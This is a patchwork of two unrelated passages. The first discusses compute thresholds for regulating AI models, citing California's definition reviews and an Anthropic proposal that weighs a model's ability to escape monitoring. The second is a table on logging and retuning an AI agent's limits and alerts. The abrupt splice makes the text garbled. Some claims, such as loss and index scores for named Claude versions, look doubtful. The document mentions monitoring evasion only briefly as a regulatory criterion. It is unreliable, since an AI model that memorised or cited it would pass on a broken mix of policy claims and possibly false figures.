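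A lower threshold would become outdated too. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would last about two years. Other measures can also miss gains in capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic proposes judging several things together, including a model's final capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring.

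One advantage of computation is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, and to consider how early, simply and verifiably anyone can tell whether a model is covered. A yearly review is sensible for any limit, though a year is a long time at the current pace of AI development. The state may also depend less on the threshold in future. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* set out recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies.

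### A review sheet

The monthly and quarterly intervals below suit an agent with a few hundred tasks a month. A busier agent needs more frequent checks.

| What to log | When to recheck | What calls for a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Binding occasions, and the violations among them | Quarterly | The upper bound is above the tolerable rate: don't loosen. Hardly any binding occasions: add a tighter alert or stage tests |
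| How far each task was from the limit | Monthly | No task came near it: add a lower warning level. Many stopped just short: review those tasks |
| Whether each reviewed flag was correct | Monthly | Too few are correct to repay the reviews: loosen the alert |
| Violations found in a random sample of unflagged tasks | Monthly | Any at all: re-estimate the miss rate, and tighten the alert if the misses are costly |
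| Model, instructions, tools, prices and teammates | At every change | Any change that could affect behaviour or cost: start a new count and recalculate the limit |
| Exceptions and increases granted | Quarterly | The owner grants nearly all of them: raise the limit |
| Harm from actions that complied | At once | A single serious case: tighten the limit or block the action |
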